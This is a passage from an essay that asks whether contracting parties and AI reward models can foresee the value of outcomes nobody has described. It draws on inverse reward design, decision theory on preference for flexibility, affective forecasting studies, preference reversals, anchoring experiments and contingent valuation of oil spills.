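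The game also requires more description than the theorem does. Its reward function takes states and actions as inputs, so whoever sets up the game has to specify them all first. In a footnote, Maskin and Tirole mention economic models of this kind, in which the parties can describe the possible actions but don't yet know how much each will be worth. Their own theorem is for parties who can't describe the actions either. One could calculate a distribution of payoffs from the game's probabilities for states and θ, but only by using the list of states, which the theorem doesn't require.

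Leike and colleagues also object that the method replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior. They doubt that people can observe their own reward functions, because users are usually not aware of all their preferences. If users could observe their reward functions, they might as well give them to the system directly.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to the problem of indescribable states, because it starts with something the designer forgot. An engineer thinking of grass and dirt rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava. It treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants, taking into account where she expected to use it. A reward function that also penalized lava would have led to the same behavior in a place without lava,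 so the robot can't rule out that she wants lava avoided.

The method gives each possible set of true weights w, one for each feature of the terrain, the probability

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the set of weights the engineer wrote, M̃ is the environment she had in mind, and P(w) is the prior. The term φ̃ is the average count of each feature the robot would encounter there if it followed her reward. A higher β means more trust in her skill, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done. If the environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the product w·φ̃. Her reward then adds nothing to the robot's prior information about lava.

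In the tests, lava covered about 5% of the new map. In the harder tests, the engineer's reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The robot drew a sample of reward functions that fitted the evidence and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the engineer's reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the program could classify lava as the target.

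These results show that a robot can respond sensibly to a state nobody described, but they don't give it the foresight the theorem requires. Suppose that, under the prior, the weight on an unknown terrain is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes average reward ignores the terrain, while one that plans for the worst case avoids it. The cautious robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

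The plant and the mine could use their forecast to decide how much to spend on washing equipment and what price to set, because 0.7 was the total probability of the states that led to pattern A. The three equal chances in the example, by contrast, are not based on how often unknown terrain turns out to be lava or gold. *Inverse Reward Design* requires the prior to give some weight to a good approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no simple weighting of the three colors would capture what the engineer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, assumes only that there is a prior and that a computer can approximately update it. The papers' assumptions make the calculation possible, but they don't ensure that the prior is a good forecast.

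To turn the prior into a forecast, the engineer would have to supply information about terrain she has never thought of, such as how often it is dangerous and how bad the damage tends to be. She might have some idea of both from past projects, even if she could not name any new hazard.

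## Whether people can foresee the value of outcomes they cannot name

A commuter can know how long her drive is likely to take without knowing what might delay her. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, use this example to show when failing to foresee events does no harm. Construction sites, ambulances and stops for gas could all affect her choice of route, and nobody considers them all. But if she has a good estimate of the time each route takes, thinking of more causes of delay wouldn't change her choice.

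Suppose her usual route takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and an hour on the tenth. She knows the range and odds of her payoffs, which is all that Maskin and Tirole's parties need when they sign. Knowing what a particular unnamed outcome will be worth is much harder. A mystery reader may know that she loves one new book in five, but she can't say whether she will love a book that nobody has written yet. Maskin and Tirole's parties can wait until date 2 to value particular outcomes, but a reward model needs more than the odds because it has to score outcomes that nobody has rated.

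The commuter knows the odds because she has driven the route many times. Dekel and colleagues think unforeseen contingencies matter more in contracts. People often prefer short contracts because the near future is easier to foresee. If they had considered every distant event and given the ones they left out a probability of zero, they would see no advantage in a short contract. An unforeseen contingency is instead a possibility they haven't thought of but might have with more time. Just telling them that it "might or might not happen" can change their decision.

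### A list of possible tastes

Someone who knows that she may have overlooked something has a reason to keep her options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and a dish from it later. He showed that if their choices satisfy certain conditions, they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. One can write the value of a menu as

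V(menu) = sum over tastes s of p(s) × (value of the best dish on the menu under s),

where p(s) is the probability of taste s.

Suppose Ana and Beth must each choose a menu for a dinner several months away. On the night, each will be in the mood for either fish or steak.

| | Chance of a fish mood | Value of fish, steak in a fish mood | Value of fish, steak in a steak mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 8, 2 | 2, 8 |
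| Beth | 20% | 20, 5 | 1.25, 5 |

For Ana, a menu with only fish is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and so is a menu with only steak. A menu with both is worth 8, because she can order whichever she prefers on the night. If she already knew her mood, the second dish would add nothing, so wanting both shows that she is uncertain about it.

Beth's three menus are also worth 5, 5 and 8, so she would make the same choices as Ana, although she thinks a fish mood is much less likely. An observer can't infer the probabilities from their choices, because a smaller chance of a stronger preference has the same effect as a larger chance of a weaker one. The plant and the mine, by contrast, needed the probability of pattern A, which was 0.7.

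With three dishes, even the list of tastes is uncertain. Suppose someone cares only about how many dishes are on the menu. Dekel and colleagues show that she might expect to want one dish, without knowing which, and be indifferent between the other two. But she might instead expect always to rank all three without ties. Both lists lead her to prefer longer menus, but they have no tastes in common.

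Their later paper, *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), solves this problem by adding gambles to the menus. If the dishes are c, d and e, the list without second choices might value each dish at 1 in a different mood and at 0 in the other two. Under the other list, the values of c, d and e might be 2, 0 and 1 in one mood, 1, 2 and 0 in another, and 0, 1 and 2 in the last. A menu might offer c or a coin toss between d and e. Adding a coin toss between c and d contributes nothing under the list without second choices, but raises the total from 4.5 to 5 under the other list. A person's choices among such menus can therefore reveal her list, provided that she will later rank gambles by their average value.

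The probabilities are still unknown, but Dekel and colleagues suggest that they could be found if something, such as money, had the same value in every mood. Suppose that Ana and Beth have both ordered steak and can pay 10 on the night to switch to fish. Ana would never switch, because fish is worth at most 6 more to her than steak. Beth would switch in a fish mood, which has probability 0.2, and gain 5 after paying the 10, so the option is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 to her. The amounts they would pay for such options would therefore distinguish them.

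### From behavior to a contract

These results only partly support the theorem's premise. They show that someone who can't list future events may still choose as consistently as someone with a full list of future payoffs. But behaving as if she had a list doesn't mean she could write it down. In a footnote, Dekel and colleagues accept the theorem if the parties really know all the relevant payoffs and know that they share this knowledge. If the list is only an economist's summary of their behavior, the parties don't seem able to use Maskin and Tirole's mechanism, which requires them to make claims about payoffs on the list.

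Dekel and colleagues questioned whether people who face unforeseen contingencies would correctly anticipate their payoffs, and Maskin later came to share this doubt. But Dekel and colleagues also thought that dropping the assumption of correct anticipation was unlikely to lead to interesting results.

Another difficulty is that Ana knows she will choose between fish and steak, though not which she will want, while the plant and the mine can't name the kinds of coal they will choose between. Dekel and colleagues end by saying that the most interesting next step would be to study people who don't know all their possible actions. We therefore learn more from Kreps's model about new tastes for familiar things than about new things.

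Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, shows another way to find the probabilities. A retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and orders tomorrow, when she alone will know whether demand is high or low. The contract can depend on a public measure of consumer confidence, also either high or low. Suppose the two levels of confidence are equally likely, and the retailer will want a large delivery only if demand is high. If she values an extra 1% chance of a large delivery when confidence is high as much as an extra 2% chance when it is low, she must think high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. If a similar comparison shows that she thinks low demand is a third as likely when confidence is high as when it is low, she must put the probability of high demand at 80% when confidence is high and 40% when it is low.

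The supplier could work out these beliefs from the retailer's ranking of contracts and adopt them as his own. Sadowski offers this as one answer to Tirole's question of how two parties come to share a forecast. But it works only if the parties can describe enough public signals that change how likely she is to have each taste. If confidence had no connection with demand, her choices would be consistent with any probabilities. The supplier must also assume, as Sadowski acknowledges, that her beliefs predict what she will order.

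### When a new possibility comes to light

Suppose the plant and the mine both give pattern A a probability of 0.7 and pattern B a probability of 0.3, and then learn of a pattern C that neither had considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how rational people revise their beliefs after such a discovery. In ordinary Bayesian updating, people rule out possibilities and raise the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In this model, people who discover a new possibility lower the old probabilities in proportion. If the companies give C a probability of 0.1, A falls to 0.63 and B to 0.27, so A is still 7/3 times as likely as B. Karni and Vierø also assume that learning of new possibilities doesn't change how people rank gambles over the results they already knew about.

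If this is how awareness grows, the companies' old forecast remains useful for comparing A with B. But their contract still has no entry for C, and the rule doesn't determine how much probability C should get. The theory therefore weakens the premise that people can list their payoffs in advance, though it suggests that a limited forecast can remain useful after a surprise.

People may also expect to be surprised. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision makers who have beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences, and who assign a utility to consequences they can't imagine and that may not exist. Suppose the plant gives a 10% chance to something it can't imagine and values it at −20. It would pay up to 2 to avoid the risk. This is closer to what the theorem requires, but the companies can't use a single number for everything unimagined to decide which option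 to choose, or at what price, once the surprise happens. The −20 may also reflect the plant's unease about the unknown more than any evidence about how bad surprises tend to be.

### Predicting one's own reactions

None of these models shows whether people's expectations are correct. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, compare the menus a person chooses with the dishes she later picks from them. They identify the conditions under which the tastes she expected match the tastes she later has. Psychologists have tested people's foresight more directly by asking them to predict their feelings.

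In *Predicting a Changing Taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) had participants eat the same food while listening to the same piece of music on eight consecutive days. The pleasures were familiar, and the participants knew exactly what would happen to them. They predicted at the start how their liking would change, but their predictions had little or no correlation with the changes they later reported.

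Other studies looked at events that people care about more. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a denial to leave them much less happy for several years, but former assistant professors who had been denied tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people overlook how well they come to terms with bad news. Because the study compared different people, it couldn't show how wrong any one professor's prediction was, but experiments that followed the same people over time often found similar exaggeration.

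Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that much of this exaggeration came from the wording of the questions. People asked how they will feel after losing an election tend to describe how they will feel about the loss, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. When both questions concerned the event itself, people predicted their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* that many studies had avoided this problem and still found exaggeration.

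Two later studies suggest that both sides were partly right. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) followed 643 students who received exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted how intense their emotion about the event would be more accurately than how often they would feel it or what their general mood would be. People may therefore know fairly well how much they will mind a broken vase when they think about it, but overestimate how much it will affect their lives. A payoff could represent either the feeling or the effect on their lives, so a designer who asks for a rating has to decide which one she wants.

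If everyone expected losses to hurt twice as much as they do, the designer could easily correct for this by halving the predictions. It is harder to correct for people who misjudge which events will affect them most, or how their reactions will differ from other people's. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalyzed earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings. People who expected to feel worse than others tended to be right, but predictions accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how people felt.

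People who can't predict their own reaction to something can still learn from others how they are likely to react. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, using either the man's photograph and profile or only a report of how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The report reduced the average error by about half, though most of the women expected the profile to be more useful. The experiment had only 25 participants, but a second one, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation, gave a similar result.

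These women knew almost nothing about the man they would meet, yet they made better predictions than women who had read a description of him. This is good evidence that people can foresee payoffs without describing what will produce them, but only if somebody similar has already had the experience.

### Experiences that people cannot value beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't work out the value of some outcomes before experiencing them. Someone who has never tasted a durian, a pungent tropical fruit, can't know what eating one is like until she tries it. If its value to her depends on what it is like, she can't assign that value in advance, so she can't choose in the standard way, by weighting each outcome's value by its probability.

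Other experiences also change what a person wants. In Paul's best-known example, a person is offered the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have accepted, and they say they love it but that no human can understand what it is like. If she accepts, she may come to enjoy things she now finds repellent, and it isn't clear whether she should choose by her present tastes or by the ones she would acquire. Paul thinks having a first child raises both problems.

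The argument doesn't cover every new experience. Paul accepts that nobody has to be eaten by a shark to know it would be bad. A robot's owner can likewise judge many accidents she has never experienced, because she knows they would destroy things she values.

Richard Pettigrew (2015) replies in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* that people can treat uncertainty about their own values like any other uncertainty. Without knowing what the durian tastes like, the person can list the values it might have for her, give each a probability and take the weighted average. If six out of ten people similar to her rate it at 5 and the other four rate it at −10, its expected value is 3 − 4 = −1. Her list of possible values has the same role as the list of tastes in Kreps's model, and other people's reports supply the probabilities that couldn't be identified in that model. In *Expecting the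 Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) also argue that ordinary evidence, including what others say, can justify such estimates.

Paul objects that someone who makes a major decision from statistics about strangers gives up her own point of view. This may be right about choosing parenthood, but it has little force against a coal contract or a robot's reward function, where nobody expects authenticity. A more serious problem for the theorem is that the experience may have changed the people who report on it. If becoming a vampire makes people love being vampires, their enthusiasm is good evidence about how a new vampire will feel, but it doesn't settle whether a human should want to become one.

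Paul's own solution relies on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to experience and what kind of person to become. Someone can decide whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and how it would change her, without predicting whether she will enjoy it. She can also refuse an experience because she doesn't want to become a person who would like it. Such preferences can guide a choice to accept or refuse, but they don't help much with a number-based contract because they supply neither the possible payoffs nor their probabilities.

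Paul's cases also pose a problem at date 2. If the buyer in Maskin's procedure could learn a good's value only by using it, her response to the seller's test offer could reveal only her guess about her payoff. Reward learning has an advantage here, because an evaluator can try the result before she rates it. But if trying it changes her values, her rating still doesn't show what the result was worth by her earlier values.

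### Which payoffs people can foresee

People can most plausibly foresee payoffs when an unfamiliar cause has familiar effects. A company that has bought coal for 30 years may not know which impurity will matter next, but it has records of what bad deliveries cost. It also measures most of its payoffs in money, so it can estimate them without predicting how anyone will feel. Similarly, the owner of the box-moving robot could use an insurer's records to estimate her losses from accidents nobody has named.

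Even good records contain little information about rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years of records contain no example. An owner who relied on them could forecast ordinary breakages accurately and still miss most of her expected loss. For example, a 1% annual chance of losing 10,000 adds 100 a year to that loss.

When an experience is new to one person but familiar to others, the others' reports can supply the odds, as they did for the speed daters. Such a forecast is more accurate for a large group than for any one member, and it works best when the experience doesn't change people's values much.

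People are probably least able to foresee the value of outcomes that are new to everyone or that change the people who judge them. A relationship with an AI companion that someone talks to every day for years may fit both descriptions. Before it starts, the user has no record of such relationships to consult. By the time she can report on its value, her answer may depend on what the companion has led her to want.

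## Whether valuations exist before anyone asks for them

By date 2, the buyer in Maskin's procedure knows that the good is worth 10 to her. She may want to lie about this, and the test offers and fines give her a reason not to. But the procedure doesn't provide for a buyer who has examined the good, wants to be honest and still has no value to report.

Many psychologists think people often have no valuation until someone asks for one. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates this with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, like someone reporting an existing value with some error. The second says he calls them as they are, like someone who knows her values as surely as the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third remark best fits the evidence on complex, important and perhaps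 unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

A constructed preference is a valuation that someone puts together while answering a question. Slovic draws on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker" with no master list of values to consult. Such a person might start from a number in the question and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common. These methods can favor different options, so the answer may depend on which method the question prompts.

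The theorem requires each party's payoff for an outcome to be the same regardless of how it is measured. Slovic calls this requirement procedure invariance. If it fails, two procedures that should be equivalent can produce different payoffs for the same outcome, and there may be no fact about which payoff is right.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested procedure invariance with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average.

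In their first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair, using imaginary money. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 students, or 73%, asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safer bet.

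Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about his answers. On three occasions he had chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, with small possible losses on both. He priced the safer bet at 400 each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He told them he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. If he acts on these answers, he will swap the long shot for the safer bet, sell that for 400, and buy back the long shot for 550, leaving him with the bet he started with and 150 fewer points.

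The effect also appeared among gamblers with their own money at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran the experiment at a casino in Las Vegas, where 44 people, seven of them professional dealers, completed the game. When the bets favored the player, participants chose the safer one 229 times and later put a higher price on the long shot in 185 of those cases (81%). With unfavorable bets the pattern reversed, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted, and people who had chosen the long shot usually offered to pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safer bet.

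Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later tested this by adding a sum of cash to the choices. The student who priced the long shot at about 550 and the other bet at about 400 could choose between the long shot and 475 points for certain. If he took the 475, he must have overpriced the long shot. Slovic reports that this kind of overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Only 10% came from circular preferences.

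This matters for Maskin's procedure because the buyer states a value, which is then tested with a choice. Suppose an honest buyer says the good is worth 10. The seller challenges her and offers her one unit at 9 or no trade, and she finds she would rather keep the 9. Her refusal is treated as proof that she lied, and she is fined 20. Nobody has run this experiment with the general mechanism, but the reversals suggest that a seller could profit by challenging honest buyers who state higher values than they would choose to pay.

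The effect also occurs without risk. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They took the earlier payment 74% of the time, yet 75% of the time they put a higher cash price on the later one. The effect also occurs when the options pay the respondents nothing. Given two highway safety programs, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice.

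In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these findings. They listed 13 possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment, and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes and explained the task more carefully, with little more success. In the 1990s, two teams made the reversals disappear in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

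### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

People in the markets that removed the reversals learned to give consistent answers, but consistent answers can still be arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then stated the most she would pay for it, knowing that a random procedure might hold her to either answer.

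Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

The students might have been unsure how much they would enjoy the products. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which participants heard through headphones before saying how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. In one experiment, 90 students priced three lengths of the noise, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest.

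| Length of noise | Average price when the shortest came first | Average price when the longest came first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The group that began with the shortest noise asked for almost $2 more at every length than the other group, as Ariely and colleagues had expected. Whatever length came first, the students chose a price fairly close to an arbitrary starting figure, again from their social security numbers, and then adjusted it upward for longer noises or downward for shorter ones. Both groups therefore asked for more money for longer noises, so either column alone looks like the prices of people who know how much the noise bothers them.

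Such consistency requires only a memory of one's earlier answers and a sense of which option is better. Ariely and colleagues imagine someone who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. She could say either yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine. If she says yes, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25. Her later answers will fit together whichever answer she gives first. An observer who sees only her answers can't tell whether they came from a value she already had or from an accidental first decision.

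In the theorem, an arbitrary starting point would do little damage if it added the same amount to every valuation, because the difference made by the seller's research would stay the same. But Ariely and colleagues compared the prices for different lengths of noise and found that anchors changed the prices while leaving the ratios between them about the same. The differences therefore change, which affects the seller's incentives. In the earlier example, a good was worth 8, 10 or 10.5 to the buyer if the seller spent 1, 2 or 3 on research, so he did best by spending 2. Suppose a low first figure leads the buyer to halve all her valuations, to 4, 5 and 5.25. After subtracting the research, the seller has 3, 3 and 2.25, and no longer has a reason to spend 2 instead of 1.

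Trading didn't remove the effect. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. In each round, the three lowest bidders listened to it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Groups that had first considered a payment of 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and groups that had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents. Bids within a group moved closer together over nine rounds, but groups with different starting figures did not converge.

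It is uncertain how far these results extend. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List later reported failing to replicate the effect, although Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, argue that their results were entirely consistent with the original. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis (2012) raised a more serious doubt. They used starting figures that participants could see were random, and found almost no effect on valuations of familiar or unfamiliar goods. Social security numbers are less obviously irrelevant. In a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants said they had thought the number was informative.

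Ariely and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They gave 44 students three suggested payments in turn, each with a different noise. Students who saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents asked for an average of 45 cents for the last noise, while those who saw them in the opposite order asked for 63 cents. If the students had treated the figures as information, the order should not have mattered. Still, the safest conclusion is that people without a settled price are easily influenced by figures that seem meaningful. A party to a contract can supply such a figure. If the mine is the first to suggest what a new kind of coal is worth, the plant's manager will probably take the suggestion as information, even though the mine gains from a high price.

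### Putting a price on a damaged coast

For decades, environmental economists have asked people to value things they have never priced. In surveys using a method called contingent valuation, they describe a change, such as cleaner water, and ask what people would pay for it. Slovic thinks people are likely to construct their answers in unfamiliar tasks like this. In one experiment he describes, respondents compared better air quality with a better computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. This may be because clean air is the nobler choice, while computers have familiar prices.

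The method became a legal issue after March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Most Americans would never visit that coast, but many cared about it, and the state wanted to know what their loss was worth. Richard Carson and colleagues (1992) asked about 1,000 people across the country whether they would vote for a one-time tax to prevent a similar spill there over the next ten years. The median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion nationwide. By then, Exxon had settled with the state and federal governments for about $1 billion. It also paid for research that challenged the method.

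In the best-known of those studies, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the answers measured the value of birds, each bird would be worth 4 cents to a household in the smallest case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest.

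Similarly, a study by Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that people in Ontario would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake as to clean all the polluted lakes in the province. Ariely and colleagues cite this study and connect such results with their own. Answers depend much more on the amount when one person values both a small and a large amount than when different people value one amount each. People who hear about only one amount have nothing to compare it with, whereas anyone who has already priced one lake knows that several should cost more.

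Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the design of the bird survey. Desvousges and colleagues interviewed people in shopping malls and told them that the birds at stake were either less than 1% or about 2% of the population. Respondents may have reasonably concluded that the species would be fine in every case.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for oil spill claims, asked a panel whether such surveys were reliable enough to use. The panel's chairmen were Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, whose theory of securities Maskin and Tirole compare with their own. In 1993 the panel concluded that a good survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended that interviewers meet people in person, describe the damage accurately, and ask for a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost. It also recommended that they remind people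 of their budgets and of other places like the damaged one, and let them decline to vote. The panel wanted researchers to show that people would pay more to prevent greater damage.

These rules deal with several ways a question can shape an answer. For example, people have more practice at voting than at naming a price for a coastline. But respondents may treat the stated cost as a hint about what the coast is worth.

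Economists were still divided in 2012, when the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published opposing articles. Jerry Hausman, in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, argued that people overstate what they would pay when the payment is imaginary, demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and respond too little to the size of the benefit. He thought having no number was better than using one from such a survey. Carson, in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available*, replied that well-designed surveys usually find higher values for larger benefits. He argued that refusing to use them often means counting environmental losses as zero.

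A much larger survey followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. In *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (2017), Richard Bishop and colleagues gave one group a list of injuries that included oiled marshes and dead birds. A second group's list added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other animals. Households would pay an average of at least $136 to prevent the injuries on the first list and $153 to prevent those on the second. Across all households, the higher figure came to $17.2 billion.

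The answers therefore varied with the amount of damage even though each group saw only one list, unlike the answers in the bird survey. This is better evidence than one person's consistent answers, but it doesn't settle what the damage was worth. Hausman prefers a stricter test, which requires the values of the parts to add up to the value of the whole. If a third group had heard only about the additional injuries and had offered $100 to prevent them, the answers would fail this test, because the parts would total $236 and the whole only $153.

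Contingent valuation has the same timing as the theorem. Researchers ask about the damage after it has happened, when they can describe it, so nobody has to foresee oil on a particular marsh. But the researchers never put the answers to a test like Maskin's, because the households don't have to buy protection for the coast at the price they named.

### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to remove preference reversals, later proposed that people often have preferences they haven't yet discovered. In his 1996 account of this "discovered preference hypothesis", people's first choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive and may look inconsistent. With practice, feedback and real incentives, they come to understand the setting and choose according to stable preferences.

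The markets in which reversals disappeared support Plott, because they gave people the practice and penalties he thinks they need. But people who lose money by being inconsistent may learn to be consistent without discovering anything about what they want. A better test is whether people who start from different figures end up with the same valuation. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments with the noise, they did not, even after nine rounds and direct experience of what they were pricing. Plott could reply that those experiments did not penalize people for arbitrary prices, and that nine rounds were too few.

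Itamar Simonson defends existing preferences in a different way in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He accepts that people construct many of their choices, but thinks they also have inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like or dislike things. These can lie dormant until a person encounters the thing. For example, a hotel guest offered a soft, medium or firm pillow might choose the medium one only because it looks like a safe compromise. Although a different list would have changed her choice, how well she sleeps on the pillow depends mostly on her neck.

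The three views lead to different predictions about an outcome that is new to everyone:

| View | First answers | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Depend on how someone asks | Stay consistent with the first answers, whatever those were |
| Discovered | Are unreliable | Converge after enough practice with feedback |
| Inherent | Say little if people have only a description | Reveal a lasting like or dislike once people try the outcome |

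Plott's hypothesis offers little help with one-time events such as disasters, because nobody gets to practice. Simonson's view supports reward learning when evaluators can try an outcome before judging it. Neither view implies that people know their valuations at signing, but the theorem requires them to know only how likely each possible valuation is at that stage.

These views also don't have to conflict on every outcome. A person may inherently dislike a noise and still construct the price at which she would listen to it. Ariely and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked students to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding spoiled milk. The starting figures that had changed the students' prices had no detectable effect on their rankings.

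### Hidden, partly formed or absent

Before a person answers, her valuation of an outcome may be hidden, partly formed or absent. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions among the responses of people who judge AI systems' answers. It places these responses on a spectrum from genuine preferences through constructed ones to "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no view but reply anyway. The distinctions apply equally to contracts.

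If the buyer has a valuation but doesn't yet know it, the theorem's premise can still hold, because she has a true payoff and the only problem is finding it. Maskin's procedure can't find it for her, because it is designed to reveal to a court what she already knows. She would need to try the good, or practice with similar ones, before date 2. The contract could allow time for this without describing the good.

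A partly formed valuation is more like a range than a number. Suppose the buyer is sure that a good is worth at least 6 and at most 10 to her, and nothing more precise is true. If it costs 3 to make, the parties should trade, and the range is precise enough to show this. If it costs 8, there may be no answer to whether they should. The price is a problem in both cases, since Maskin's rule sets it at v + c + k, and any v from 6 to 10 would be equally honest. The seller could gain up to 4 by influencing which figure she settles on, which might be cheaper than improving the good. At best, the theorem then guarantees payoffs within a range, not exact payoffs.

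Repeated questions can show how wide the range is. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may still be worth using, provided the variation comes from considerations that matter. If her answer changes with the order of the options or the wording of the question, the change reflects how she was asked more than what she values. A person with a hidden value should give similar answers to different questions once she has enough experience, while a person whose value is only partly formed should give answers that vary within limits.

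People may sometimes have no prior value for an outcome, or even a sense of whether it is good or bad. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies of this in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*. In one, Ariely offered to read poetry to his students. He first asked some whether they would pay to listen and others whether they would listen if paid. The first group went on to offer money, and the second went on to demand it. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings, so each student's answers could be consistent even though the groups disagreed about whether the reading was a benefit or a burden. Even people who had sampled an experience sometimes had trouble telling whether it was good or bad.

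The theorem's premise fails in such a case. The parties can't foresee the probabilities of payoffs that don't exist until someone asks about them, except by predicting what the question will lead them to say. A mechanism would still return a number, but its questions would have helped create it, and no independent payoff would exist for the number to match.

Purely commercial contracts can mostly avoid this problem. A new impurity's cost to the power plant depends on boiler repairs and lost output, whether or not anyone has asked the manager about it, but there are no comparable financial records for valuing a changed landscape.

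Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic applied this idea to environmental surveys. If people build their valuations while answering, survey designers should work "as architects" and help them consider each aspect of the outcome, then decide how much weight it deserves. Contracting parties could likewise agree at signing on how they will work out the value of something new. They would not have to describe it in advance, but they would be committing to a process without knowing even the probabilities of the payoffs it could produce.

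## How stable the judgments used to train AI are

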